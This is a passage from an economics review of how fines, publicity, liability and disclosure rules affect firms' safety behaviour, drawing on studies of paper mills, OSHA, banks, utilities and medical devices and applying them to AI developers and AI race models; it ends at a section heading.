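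Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in a model of price-fixing. A higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge its customers more, but only if the authorities run a leniency program, which offers lighter penalties to members who confess. Leniency is often proposed as a way to get firms to report their own problems, so its interaction with higher fines is worth considering.

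These models also weaken an older argument for very large fines. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* traces the argument to the economist Gary Becker, who reasoned in 1968 that a government could save money by inspecting less and raising fines enough to keep the expected penalty the same. Firms would then comply as before. In Malik (1990), *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, offenders can spend money to avoid detection. Society bears that cost too, so the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one.

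Hiding can also make a firm worse at its ordinary work. Sanchirico notes that lawyers routinely advise clients not to put things in writing. People who follow this advice too broadly forget what a meeting decided, or redo work because of a misunderstanding. An AI company whose engineers avoided writing down failed tests would lose much of what the tests could have taught them. Hiding also takes time when a firm has little to spare. According to a US government brief that Sanchirico quotes, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen told its Enron auditors to prioritize its document policy even as they faced mounting time pressure over Enron's accounting problems, and they shredded papers on an unprecedented scale.

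Sanchirico finds that punishing the cover-up as well as the violation gives offenders a reason to hide less, but also gives those who still hide something a reason to take more care to conceal that they did. It does make the original violation less attractive. To reduce concealment itself, Sanchirico prefers investigative procedures that exploit people's poor memories and fragile alliances. For example, a manager who tells subordinates to shred documents may keep a few to trade for leniency later.

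### Reasons not to look

A firm can avoid having to hide a fault by not testing for one. Suppose a firm called Birch can run a $2 million test that has a 20 percent chance of revealing a fault. The fault would cause $60 million of harm if left alone and cost $15 million to repair. If Birch has to pay for all harm, it runs the test, because testing and any repair cost $5 million on average, while skipping the test costs $12 million.

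If Birch has to pay only for faults it knew about, it doesn't test, because testing costs $5 million and skipping the test costs nothing. A larger penalty wouldn't change that, since the penalty never applies to a firm that doesn't know about the fault. The result reverses if the law also holds firms responsible for faults that a reasonable search would have found.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyzes several such rules. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, leads firms to gather the right amount of information. Negligence rules that require adequate research, or assume that the firm has done it, have the same effect. Other negligence rules can lead firms to gather too much or too little.

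Disclosure laws can discourage testing even if there is no liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compare firms that must reveal what they learn about their products with firms that may withhold it. Mandatory disclosure is better for customers if what firms know is fixed. But firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold bad news.

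Suppose customers will pay $100 for a product they know is safe, $60 for one they know is risky, and $80 if they can't tell, because half of all products are risky. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is equally likely to raise or lower the price by $20, so on average the firm earns nothing extra to cover the cost of testing. Under voluntary disclosure, suppose half of the firms test and those with bad results stay silent. Customers can't tell them from firms that never tested, so every silent firm gets about $73. A firm that tests has an even chance of getting $100 instead of $73. On average, the test earns the firm about $13 more per product, so the firm will test if the cost per product is lower than that.

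A 2006 working-paper version by Polinsky and Shavell shows that this difference between the two disclosure rules disappears under strict liability but remains under negligence. Under strict liability, firms don't mind revealing risks, probably because customers who expect full compensation for any harm have no reason to pay less for a riskier product.

A law that requires firms to run tests, as well as report the results, stops them from choosing to stay ignorant. But a fixed list of tests can go out of date, and a firm might run them badly.

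Two crackdowns with the same fine can have opposite effects on testing, depending on what led to the punishment. Birch has a reason to run fewer tests if a regulator punishes Alder mainly because of Alder's own test results, and a reason to run more if the regulator punishes Alder for failing to test.

### Races between developers

Competition can limit how careful a firm is even if it takes the regulator's threats seriously. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

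A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would want to cut its own precautions to overtake it. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, safety is 0.3 when *e* is 1 and 0.6 when *e* is 0.5. With the same lead, the leader takes every precaution if *e* is 0.3 or lower.

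Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams, greater enmity between teams, and better information about capabilities can each increase the danger. Better information can do so because a leader that knows it is barely ahead has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

Their model has no regulator, but adding one shows whose memory of a crackdown matters. Suppose a winner that took no precautions expects a penalty equal to a quarter of the prize, and the penalty shrinks to nothing at full safety. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.5 if both teams expect the penalty or if only the runner-up does. It stays at 0.3 if only the leader expects the penalty, because the runner-up is as willing to skip precautions as before and the leader would risk losing the race by slowing down.

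In this version of the race, punishing the leading developer doesn't improve safety unless its closest competitor also fears punishment. Deterring other developers (general deterrence) therefore matters more than deterring the one punished (specific deterrence). A large enough penalty on the leader alone could drive it out of the race, but a team that doesn't fear the regulator would then win.

### Who does the safety work

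Developers also share the work of making a product safe with the companies that adapt their models. For example, a hospital software firm might build a medical chatbot on a general-purpose model from a frontier developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating only the company that adapts the model can make the final product less safe.

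In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings the product to a safety level *β*₀ at a cost of *β*₀². The specialist then raises it to *β*₁ at a cost of (*β*₁ − *β*₀)². Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals *β*₁, and here the two companies split it equally. Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, to a final level of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

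Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the companies already achieve. The developer can then spend nothing, because the specialist will still have to reach 0.49. With the equal split, the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005, while safety falls to 0.49. In the paper's own worked example, the companies renegotiate the split after the rule appears, and safety falls by the same amount.

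A weaker requirement can reduce safety more. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 causes the developer to stop contributing, and the final product only just meets the floor. A floor slightly above 0.375 therefore reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer no longer gains by relying on the specialist, so the floor changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor reduces safety however the two companies share the revenue.

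Regulating both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company's safety spending increases the other's revenue, but neither takes that into account when acting alone. Both would gain if both spent more, but neither can trust the other to do so. Binding requirements solve this problem, which may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

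The model assumes that everyone knows the requirements and that companies either meet them or leave the market. Memories of a crackdown are less reliable, and when they fade, a product can end up less safe than if there had been no crackdown. Suppose the authorities ban a medical chatbot, and everyone concludes that specialists will have to reach 0.4. The developer stops contributing. If the specialist later decides that nobody is checking, it adds only the 0.25 it would have added without regulation. Final safety is then 0.25, half of what it was before the crackdown.

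In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no such backfiring in a model with one developer and several competing customers. The customers, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots, bear the cost of accidents. They and the developer can both pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the customers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

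In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the customers' products never lowers safety investment. A standard below what customers already do has no effect, and a higher one raises investment. Tsoy attributes the different result in Laufer and colleagues' model to its simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of bargaining probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fees after it has invested, so it can charge for the safety work it saves its customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before they invest, so the developer gets nothing extra for sparing the specialist some work.

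Regulating the developer may only change who does the safety work. Suppose each travel agency wants 100 units of safety training and the developer supplies 30, so each agency adds 70. If an audit forces the developer to supply 50, each agency cuts back to 50 and the total is still 100. The agencies save money, but safety rises only if the auditor demands more than 100. Very strict standards reduce profits in either case, and could lead customers to avoid AI or the developer to leave the market.

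Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday failures such as toxic language or bad advice, not catastrophes. Still, the model suggests another way fear of arbitrary bans could reduce ordinary commercial safety work. The risk of such a ban, which safety training cannot lower, reduces what firms expect to earn from each product, so they tend to invest less in making it safe.

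## Surveys and inspection records: whether firms notice and remember penalties

In the models from the last two sections, when a regulator punishes Alder, Birch hears about it, revises its estimate of its own risk, and changes what it spends. Real managers may miss the news, forget it, or act on it without revising any estimate. Researchers have asked managers what they remember and checked whether other firms commit fewer violations after a penalty. Managers remember few details, but violations at other firms can fall by more than half.

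### What managers remembered

Thornton and colleagues based their telephone survey on eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in the second half of 2000, including the Denver electroplating case. For each penalty, they called a random sample of facilities in the same industry and area and asked for the person responsible for environmental compliance. Four in five agreed to talk, resulting in the 233 interviews. About 70 percent of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

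When interviewers described the offense behind the penalty in the respondent's own industry, only 42 percent recognized it. But 89 percent remembered at least one fine against another company in the past year or two, and 71 percent could describe a particular case. Nearly all of those who described a case knew what the company had done, but somewhat fewer knew what had happened to the company. The cases they remembered mostly involved unusually large fines or jail sentences.

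Respondents had a poor sense of how common and how large fines were. The median respondent could recall eight recent fines anywhere in the United States, although 31 companies had received environmental fines in Louisiana alone in a single year. Many respondents couldn't guess the fine for the offense the interviewer described. Of those who guessed, 68 percent guessed too low by roughly a factor of ten.

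Many of them probably had little chance to hear about the cases. *Tracking Deterrent Messages in Environmental Enforcement*, by Kagan, Thornton and Gunningham, covers the same project and reports that only 10 of 40 EPA press releases about penalties led to more than 15 news stories. Wide coverage seemed to require a fine of more than $4 million or a very long jail sentence.

### Why they acted

In the interviews, 63 percent said that news of a penalty at another company had led their facility to do something. That figure covers any case at any time. Thornton and colleagues guess that 10 to 20 percent acted on the particular case in their industry. They multiplied the roughly 60 percent who had ever responded by the 40 percent who had heard of the case, got 24 percent, and lowered it because they suspected it was too high.

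Reviewing existing environmental programs was the most common response, at 57 percent of facilities. About a third installed new equipment, which suggests that some responses were expensive.

Respondents were no more likely to have acted if they thought detection and a fine were probable, and the size of the fine they expected made no difference either. Larger companies were more likely to have acted, as were companies whose managers could describe specific cases. The odds that a facility had acted rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each case its manager could describe, up to two. Managers who thought penalties could shut a plant down were also more likely to have acted, but this result was no longer statistically significant without the Colorado electroplaters.

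Thornton and colleagues conclude that most of these firms were already trying to comply, and that the penalties worked mainly as reminders and reassurance rather than as threats. Consistent with this, 85 percent of respondents called the actual penalty in the case from their industry reasonable when they learned what it was, and most of the others thought it too lenient.

The project also included 34 longer interviews at chemical and electroplating companies, where managers rarely thought their own firms resembled those that regulators had punished. Only 2 of 17 chemical companies told Kagan and colleagues that a penalty against another firm had influenced a specific action, and the large chemical companies said such news hadn't influenced them at all. Yet the electroplaters and smaller chemical firms thought punishment for a serious violation was almost inevitable. "You either comply or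 get out of the business," one manager said. This is the implicit general deterrence described earlier, which comes from years of enforcement rather than from any one case.

These findings all rely on managers' own accounts. Managers may have wanted to seem responsive, or may have been reluctant to admit that their companies had needed to change. Thornton and colleagues doubt that either bias was large, because the most common answer was a modest one, that the facility had reviewed its programs. Reverse causation is harder to rule out, since managers who already worry about pollution may pay more attention to cases and so remember more of them. The questions about risk also concerned a company that had committed the described offense, so a manager could rate the danger to that company as high and still think their own was safe.

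### Fines at paper mills

Pollution records show whether firms polluted less after a penalty. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the records include violations that regulators never punished, which were the majority. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators carried out 2,132 inspections but imposed only 24 fines for these pollutants, averaging $48,000.

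Shimshack and Ward compared how often mills in a state broke their limits in the year after a fine with an estimate of how often they would have done so without a recent fine. They allowed for lasting differences between mills and for inspectors' tendency to visit likely offenders. A fine reduced the chance of a violation by about 64 percent (range 31 to 75 percent) across all the mills in the state. The fined mill improved little more than the others. Including its extra improvement raises the statewide reduction only to 67 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

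General deterrence therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on anyone.

In an average month, only slightly more than 2 percent of the mills were in violation, so the two-thirds reduction amounts to one or two fewer offenders per hundred mills. Fines had no detectable effect on how far violating mills exceeded their limits.

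Mills could have responded to fines by underreporting their pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward think this is unlikely, because employees who falsified reports could go to prison and because mills didn't report more violations when an inspector was present. But the second test would miss a mill that underreported its pollution and cut its discharges only during inspections.

Violations fell sharply even though fewer than half of managers could recognize a major case in their industry. This is probably partly because the studies covered different kinds of firms. Large mills that share a regulator are likely to hear more about each other than small asbestos contractors do. But the two findings could also both be true of the same industry. More than half of the mills never broke their limits in nine years. If a fine leads only 10 or 20 percent of managers to check their equipment,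 violations could still fall sharply if those managers run the plants closest to the limit.

### Publicity as a penalty

A fine costs the offender money, and other people learn about the offense. An unannounced rule at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, let researchers study the effect of the news separately. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices were supposed to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. They sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

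A factory with a $41,000 penalty probably has much the same safety record as one with a $39,000 penalty. But crossing a cutoff between those amounts raised the chance of a press release by about 26 percentage points, according to a draft of Johnson (2017), *Regulation by Shaming*. Johnson used this jump to estimate that a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations, or about 1.7 fewer per inspection, at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers of the penalized one.

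The improvement appeared immediately and lasted at least three years. It seemed to weaken with distance but extended to workplaces 50 kilometers away. In other sectors, nothing changed at any distance.

The published version of Johnson (2020) calculates that OSHA would have to conduct 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The draft put the number at 40 or more, but it counted only inspected workplaces within 5 kilometers. The figure depends on how many neighboring workplaces one includes.

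Workplaces also became safer. The draft examined inspections prompted by a death or by an accident that hospitalized at least three workers. Over the next three years, these were 47 percent less common near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is less certain than the one for violations. Still, it is evidence that employers did more than prepare for inspections.

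Johnson concludes that the press releases improved compliance because employers feared what workers might do with the news, such as demanding higher pay or leaving. He found little sign that the releases made employers more afraid of OSHA. If employers had been trying to learn what OSHA cared about, they should have concentrated on the hazards that the press release described, but other kinds of violations fell at least as much. Compliance also improved only in places where labor unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union.

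If so, the effect of a penalty depends partly on who else learns of it and whether they can make trouble for a careless firm. A regulator could impose the same fine in two cities and have employers respond in only one.

### Whose punishment counts

Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills pay attention only to fines from their own regulator. Researchers can test this assumption in banking, because three federal agencies supervise American banks and banks in the same area often have different regulators. *Regulatory Supervision through Deterrence* (Gopalan, Hann and Mazur, 2020) compared banks that shared a punished bank's regulator with banks that had a different one, over the three years after the punishment.

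The comparison helps to show what other banks learn from an enforcement action. If they mostly learn that the local economy is in trouble, all of them should become more careful, whoever regulates them. If they learn that one agency has become stricter, only that agency's banks should respond. Those banks could even become less careful if they concluded that the agency was too busy with the punished bank to watch them.

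Only the banks with the same regulator improved. The effect was larger when Gopalan and colleagues left out 2008 to 2013, the years of the financial crisis and its aftermath, possibly because banks find it easier to raise capital in normal times. It also varied with how important the punished bank and its peers were to the regulator. Because the study treats the three years as a single period, it can't show whether most of the improvement came early and then faded.

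*The spillover effect of enforcement actions on bank risk-taking* (Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that sanctions over lending affected unsanctioned banks.

Firms also respond more when the punished firm resembles them. D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2019), in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, found that after Chinese authorities punished state-owned companies for fraudulent loan guarantees, other state-owned companies in the same place or industry cut their own guarantees. These cuts were larger than those by state-owned companies elsewhere or by nearby companies that the state didn't own, even though all of them could learn about the punishments. D'Acunto and colleagues argue that seeing a peer suffer has a sobering effect beyond the information it provides.

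This fits what the chemical managers said about not identifying with polluters. A company can know the details of a case and still decide that it concerns a different kind of company.

### How quickly the effect fades

At the paper mills, the effect of a fine faded quickly. The estimated reduction in violations fell from 64 percent in the first year to 27 percent in the second, which Shimshack and Ward couldn't statistically distinguish from no effect. The effect of an ordinary inspection shrank to about a sixth of its first-year size. This roughly matches Dilmé and Garrett's model, where firms grow more doubtful that anyone is watching as time passes without another conviction.

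OSHA's press releases had a much more lasting effect. One reason may be that the agency kept issuing them, so employers who had forgotten one soon read another. The type of violation may also matter. A press release about a poultry plant in Georgia mentioned missing guardrails and the use of flexible cords instead of fixed wiring. Once installed, a guardrail protects people even if everyone forgets why it is there, whereas keeping a mill's discharges under the limit depends more on maintenance and attention, which can slip.

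If this explanation is right, a penalty has a longer effect when firms change something physical or routine than when they are just more careful. In the telephone survey, 35 percent of facilities said they had changed their monitoring or tracking, and the same share said they had changed their management plans. These changes can outlast the managers who made them. The effect of a single review of existing programs is probably shorter, unless the review leads someone to fix a problem.

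Otherwise, a few people hold much of a firm's memory. Respondents who spent more of their time on environmental work were more likely to recognize the case from their industry. A company that eliminates an environmental manager's job, or hires someone new for it, may lose what the previous manager knew. It is hard to say how much, since none of these researchers followed managers, lawyers or directors from one job to the next.

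People outside a firm can also remember penalties. Unions seem to have done so in Johnson's study, and investors may do so elsewhere. Agarwal and Muckley (2022), in *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector*, found that when British regulators took action against a financial firm, the share prices of comparable firms also fell. This shows that investors notice penalties and expect them to affect other firms, but not that investors still ask about those penalties two years later.

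### When penalties become a cost of business

A company can also remember a penalty and still offend again. *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020) begins with the California utility PG&E. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. In 2016, a jury convicted the company of several felonies, and it received a $3 million fine, the legal maximum, along with five years of probation and an outside monitor. Less than two years after the sentence, its power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people.

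Small fines can't be the whole explanation. The fine was tiny for a company of PG&E's size, but the company's estimated liabilities from the wildfire were $30 billion, ten thousand times as much, and the prospect of such losses hadn't prevented the fire either.

In a later version of the study, *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin examine federal prosecutions of public companies from 2001 to 2018. Of 272 companies, 51 were repeat offenders. Their penalties averaged $256 million, compared with $122 million for companies that offended once. But the repeat offenders were much larger, and their penalties averaged 0.22 percent of their assets, compared with 16.84 percent for one-time offenders. Relative to company size, penalties for later offenses were smaller than those for first offenses.

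The British bank HSBC, for example, paid $1.9 billion in 2012 after admitting that it had helped drug cartels launder money. It then reached two more settlements with American prosecutors, paying $110 million over currency fraud and $192 million over helping clients evade taxes.

Lund and Sarin suggest that large companies treat such fines as a routine expense. They also point out that shareholders bear most of the cost, while the employees who broke the law may have earned bonuses or promotions from it. They therefore recommend more cases against individuals, including executives who allow crimes to happen.

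These findings seem to conflict with the paper mill findings, where fines averaging $48,000 apparently prevented most violations. But Lund and Sarin have no comparison group to show how often the same companies would have offended without the fines, and four in five didn't face a second prosecution. Large companies also have more employees who might break the law, and prosecutors may prefer famous targets, as Lund and Sarin acknowledge. A few small companies with ruinous fines could also skew the averages and account for much of the difference in relative penalties.

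The offenses also differed greatly. A mill can often avoid a violation with better maintenance, so even a modest fine may make the maintenance worthwhile. A bank that earns large profits from a crime, or that would have to supervise tens of thousands of employees more closely to prevent it, needs a much stronger incentive to comply. Whether a company treats a fine as an ordinary expense therefore depends on how much it gains or saves from the violation, as well as on how rich it is.

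### What AI developers may remember

These studies all cover older industries, so applying them to AI developers requires inference. Developers are unlikely to miss news of government action against a competitor, because there are only a few frontier companies and such action gets far more coverage than most EPA fines did. It is less certain that they would think the case applies to them. A developer that considers itself the careful one in the industry might change nothing, as the large chemical companies did.

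AI companies are also young, and few have long experience with a safety regulator. The managers who told Kagan and colleagues that breaking the rules was unthinkable worked in industries that had faced decades of environmental enforcement. Kagan and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about the early years of a regulatory program, when individual penalties may matter more. AI developers have less settled expectations about enforcement, so their first few cases could shape those expectations unusually strongly.

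Some of that expectation may come from people who used to work at banks, drug makers or large technology companies. They can bring useful habits, such as recording who approved a decision and why. But the banking results suggest that beliefs about one regulator don't carry over easily to another. A former bank compliance officer may know how bank examiners think but have little idea what an AI regulator will do. New hires could also arrive believing that a large company can simply pay its fines.

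Memory of a penalty may fade faster at AI firms than it did among employers who installed guardrails, because each new model needs new tests, much as a mill has to keep its discharges under the limit. A company could make the lesson last longer by writing it into its procedures, for example by requiring the safety team's approval before every release. But executives in a hurry can waive that requirement more easily than they could remove a guardrail.

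Johnson's results also suggest that employees could matter as much as regulators. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so a company might improve its testing to keep them, much as employers in strongly unionized areas improved safety after a press release. This would happen only if the researchers cared about the problem and the government had explained what the punished company did wrong.

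## Investment after penalties and policy reversals: power companies, drugs and medical devices

A paper mill can reduce its violations by maintaining the equipment it already has, so inspection records can't show whether a penalty changes what firms build next, or whether they keep building at all. To study this, economists have used investment records from power companies, drug makers and medical device makers. In the power industry, they have tested whether firms take a penalty as a lesson about bad management or about the government. In medicine, they can sometimes count safety work separately from other research.

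### Refused power-plant costs

A state commission sets the prices that an American electric utility with a local monopoly can charge, normally high enough for the company to recover what it spent on its plants plus a return for its investors. But the company spends the money first, and the commission decides afterward which costs customers should bear. US regulators made shareholders rather than customers bear about $19 billion of power-plant costs, mostly in the 1980s, when many nuclear plants had run far over budget.

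Such a refusal can be fair. If bad management raises the cost of a plant from $1 billion to $1.4 billion, the commission may reasonably make shareholders pay the extra $400 million. But a commission under pressure from angry customers could also refuse to let the company recover $400 million that its managers spent sensibly. The company would keep running the plant because it would lose more by closing it. This is regulatory opportunism, in which a regulator changes the terms after a firm has made an investment it cannot take back. Utilities that expect it have a reason to build less.

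In *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (2005), Thomas Lyon and John Mayo found a way to tell which lesson the utilities had drawn. A company that has just lost hundreds of millions of dollars may invest less because it distrusts the commission, because it has become more careful, or because it is short of cash, so its own spending doesn't show which explanation is right. Lyon and Mayo therefore also examined unpenalized utilities regulated by the same commission. If the commission had behaved opportunistically, those companies were also at risk and should have cut their investment. If it had punished bad management, well-run companies in the same state faced no new risk.

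The punished utilities invested less, but unpunished utilities in the same state generally did not. Most of the industry seems to have regarded the refusals as punishment for bad management. But companies with nuclear plants under construction cut their investment even when the commission had penalized only other utilities.

Those companies had invested heavily in the kind of project that commissions were refusing to pay for. They may have feared opportunism, or suspected that their own projects were badly managed too. The result for the other utilities also has limits. Utilities have a legal duty to supply their customers, so they can't cut investment as freely as a software company. And if utilities everywhere had learned to distrust their commissions after the first few refusals, a comparison between states would not show it.

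Frontier AI developers are probably more like the nuclear builders than the ordinary utilities, because they too commit large sums before a product earns anything, and the few companies involved use similar methods.

### Laws that may not last

A government can also change the terms for a whole industry without punishing anyone. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) studied renewable portfolio standards, state laws that require utilities to get a certain share of their electricity from sources such as wind and sunlight. A wind farm is worth much less without such a law, and its owner can't cheaply move it to another state.

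Fabrizio measured how far investors could trust a state to keep its renewable standard by looking at whether it had repealed a different law. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries and open them to competition, and eight later repealed them. An investor who remembered such a repeal might doubt that the state's renewable standard would last.

*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), an earlier presentation of the research, gives figures for 1990 to 2010. In states that had a standard and no repeal, companies added an average of 28 megawatts of renewable capacity per year before the standard and 204 afterward. In states with a repeal, the average rose from 45 to 108. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Fabrizio told The Daily Free Press that the standards had no significant effect in the states with a repeal after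 accounting for electricity prices, state politics, existing capacity and national trends.

Comparing two sources of demand for renewable power, the state's own standard and standards elsewhere in the region, makes distrust a more convincing explanation. A past repeal removed almost nine-tenths of the response to in-state demand but had no detectable effect on the response to regional demand. Investors seem to have worried about the unstable state's laws rather than about building there.

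The study covers only 49 states, and the eight that repealed their restructuring laws could be unusual in other ways. Fabrizio found no sign that these eight had weaker renewable standards or that other differences between the states explained the gap in investment. The results were similar when Fabrizio predicted repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elect the utility commissioners.

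Most of the utilities that Lyon and Mayo studied treated a penalty on a neighboring utility as specific to that utility, whereas the repeal of one law made the investors Fabrizio studied distrust another. One likely reason is that a penalty usually comes with an explanation of what the company did wrong, while a repeal hurts everyone who relied on the law, however careful they were.

For an AI developer, a laboratory built only to run one state's required tests is like a wind farm in a state with unstable policy, because it could lose its value if the rules change. But staff who know how to test models for dangerous abilities are useful under almost any rules.

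Companies also hold back while a law is still pending. *Investment under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a separate study from Fabrizio's similarly titled presentation, covers power-plant investment from 1996 to 2000, when many states were still deciding whether to restructure. Investment was lower where the outcome was more uncertain. The study also compared several models of how independent power producers decide to build, one of which included the value of waiting for news. Including it changed the conclusions about restructuring itself, presumably because companies may pause investment before a vote even if they expect to do well under the new law. Uncertainty about oil and gas rules likewise reduces drilling and production, according to *The Economic Impact of Uncertainty About US Regulations of the Energy Sector* (2025), which measured that uncertainty from more than 600,000 newspaper articles.

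Doubt about a law can also make companies hurry. When nobody knew whether Congress would extend a federal tax credit for wind power, developers rushed to finish their wind farms, because a farm had to be producing electricity before the credit expired to qualify. Some built before better turbines were available.

### Safer scanners after an overdose scandal

Unlike power company data in megawatts, medical device records can sometimes show whether firms became more careful, because patents and product applications describe what an invention is for.

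In October 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that a medical center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans of the brain. The hospital had set up its scanner wrongly. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles about medical radiation over two years, and Congress held a hearing. The FDA investigated and eventually found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the scanner makers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules, but it sent the industry's trade association a letter suggesting improvements.

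In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) examined how manufacturers responded. They divided American patents for radiation imaging into eight safety categories, which covered controlling radiation, shielding people from it or detecting malfunctions, and 132 other categories. Patenting in the other categories stayed steady. In the safety categories, it rose to about 3.4 applications per category a year, about 110 percent more than the 1.6 they would have expected without the scandal. When they used other medical devices for comparison, such as ultrasound machines or replacement joints, most estimates of the increase were between 56 and 87 percent.

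Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose by about 30 percent relative to applications for other devices. The increase came from applications whose safety summaries mentioned "dose", with no clear change in the rest. Safety work therefore rose, with little sign that it displaced other innovation in these devices.

Some of the new features were cheap, such as a display of the dose or a warning when it passed a preset limit. Others required manufacturers to give up something customers valued. Iterative reconstruction, which builds an image by repeatedly improving on a first guess, could reduce the dose by up to 90 percent. The technique dated from the 1970s, but the industry had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce a single slice, while the usual method took 30 seconds. Even on modern computers it was still slower than the usual method, and by one estimate radiologists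 needed about 90 days to get used to the look of its images. GE and Siemens nevertheless adopted it in 2010, followed by Toshiba and Philips in 2011.

The response thus extended to Siemens and Philips, whose scanners weren't involved in the accidents. Galasso and Luo argue that customers had become willing to pay for safety. The use of high-radiation scans among Medicare patients fell by about 20 percent relative to other imaging, yet hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners, which gave manufacturers a market for safer ones. The spread to other manufacturers resembles general deterrence, but fear of the government probably wasn't the main cause, since the FDA had found no violation and ordered no recall.

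Their theory also suggests that a scare's overall effect on innovation depends on how safe existing products are. A scare leads companies to drop some riskier products and develop some safer ones. If existing products are much less safe than science allows, new safety work is likely to outweigh what companies abandon. If products are already about as safe as anyone knows how to make them, companies may only abandon projects, which would reduce innovation overall.

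This gives some reason for optimism about AI developers, because they know of many precautions they could use more, such as longer testing and stricter filters. But a hospital can compare two scanners' radiation doses numerically, whereas a business choosing between two AI models can't easily compare the chances that each will help someone build a weapon, and most of the victims wouldn't be its customers anyway.

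### Suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

The plastics in a heart valve or an artificial joint often come from large chemical companies that do most of their business with other industries. In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with them. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants named the silicone suppliers. Other suppliers realized they could face enormous claims over products they had neither designed nor tested, and more and more of them stopped selling to implant makers.

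Galasso and Luo (2019) found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that patenting of implants then fell by 36 percent relative to other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the decline was in devices that hadn't caused the lawsuits. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of materials caused the decline, because a drop in patient demand should have affected both groups. The chemical companies' patenting of polymers didn't fall, even at DuPont, since implants were a small part of their market.

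In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. It never rose above its normal level to make up for the lost years, so companies seem to have abandoned some inventions. The recovery may have been slow because suppliers still remembered the lawsuits after the danger had passed, though new research also takes time.

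Galasso and Luo estimate a loss of at least $4.1 billion a year from devices that never reached the market. They didn't estimate how many injuries patients avoided as a result, so it remains unclear whether the lawsuits did more harm than good.

Scanner manufacturers and polymer suppliers both had reason to worry about harm to patients, but only the manufacturers could reduce it. A polymer supplier couldn't redesign a jaw implant, so its only reliable protection was to leave the market, which cost it little. The supplier was in a similar position to Birch when Birch thinks careful companies are almost as likely to be banned as careless ones, except that Birch has only one business.

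Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen, because harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are small firms that could go bankrupt and leave their suppliers to pay the damages. A frontier developer that sells access to its model might, for example, refuse to serve medical start-ups. This would protect patients from the start-ups' mistakes but also deprive them of any safer products the start-ups might have developed.

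Lawsuits against the companies that design a product seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies introduced fewer new medical devices in a category affected by lawsuits, but not in other categories. Their patenting didn't slow, and the lawsuits appeared to lead them to develop safer devices. Less liability can even mean less innovation, because doctors who have less to lose from a mistake have less reason to want equipment that prevents it. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reports that the same two economists found that device patents fell by 14 percent in states that had limited malpractice liability.

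### Drug companies after a safety warning

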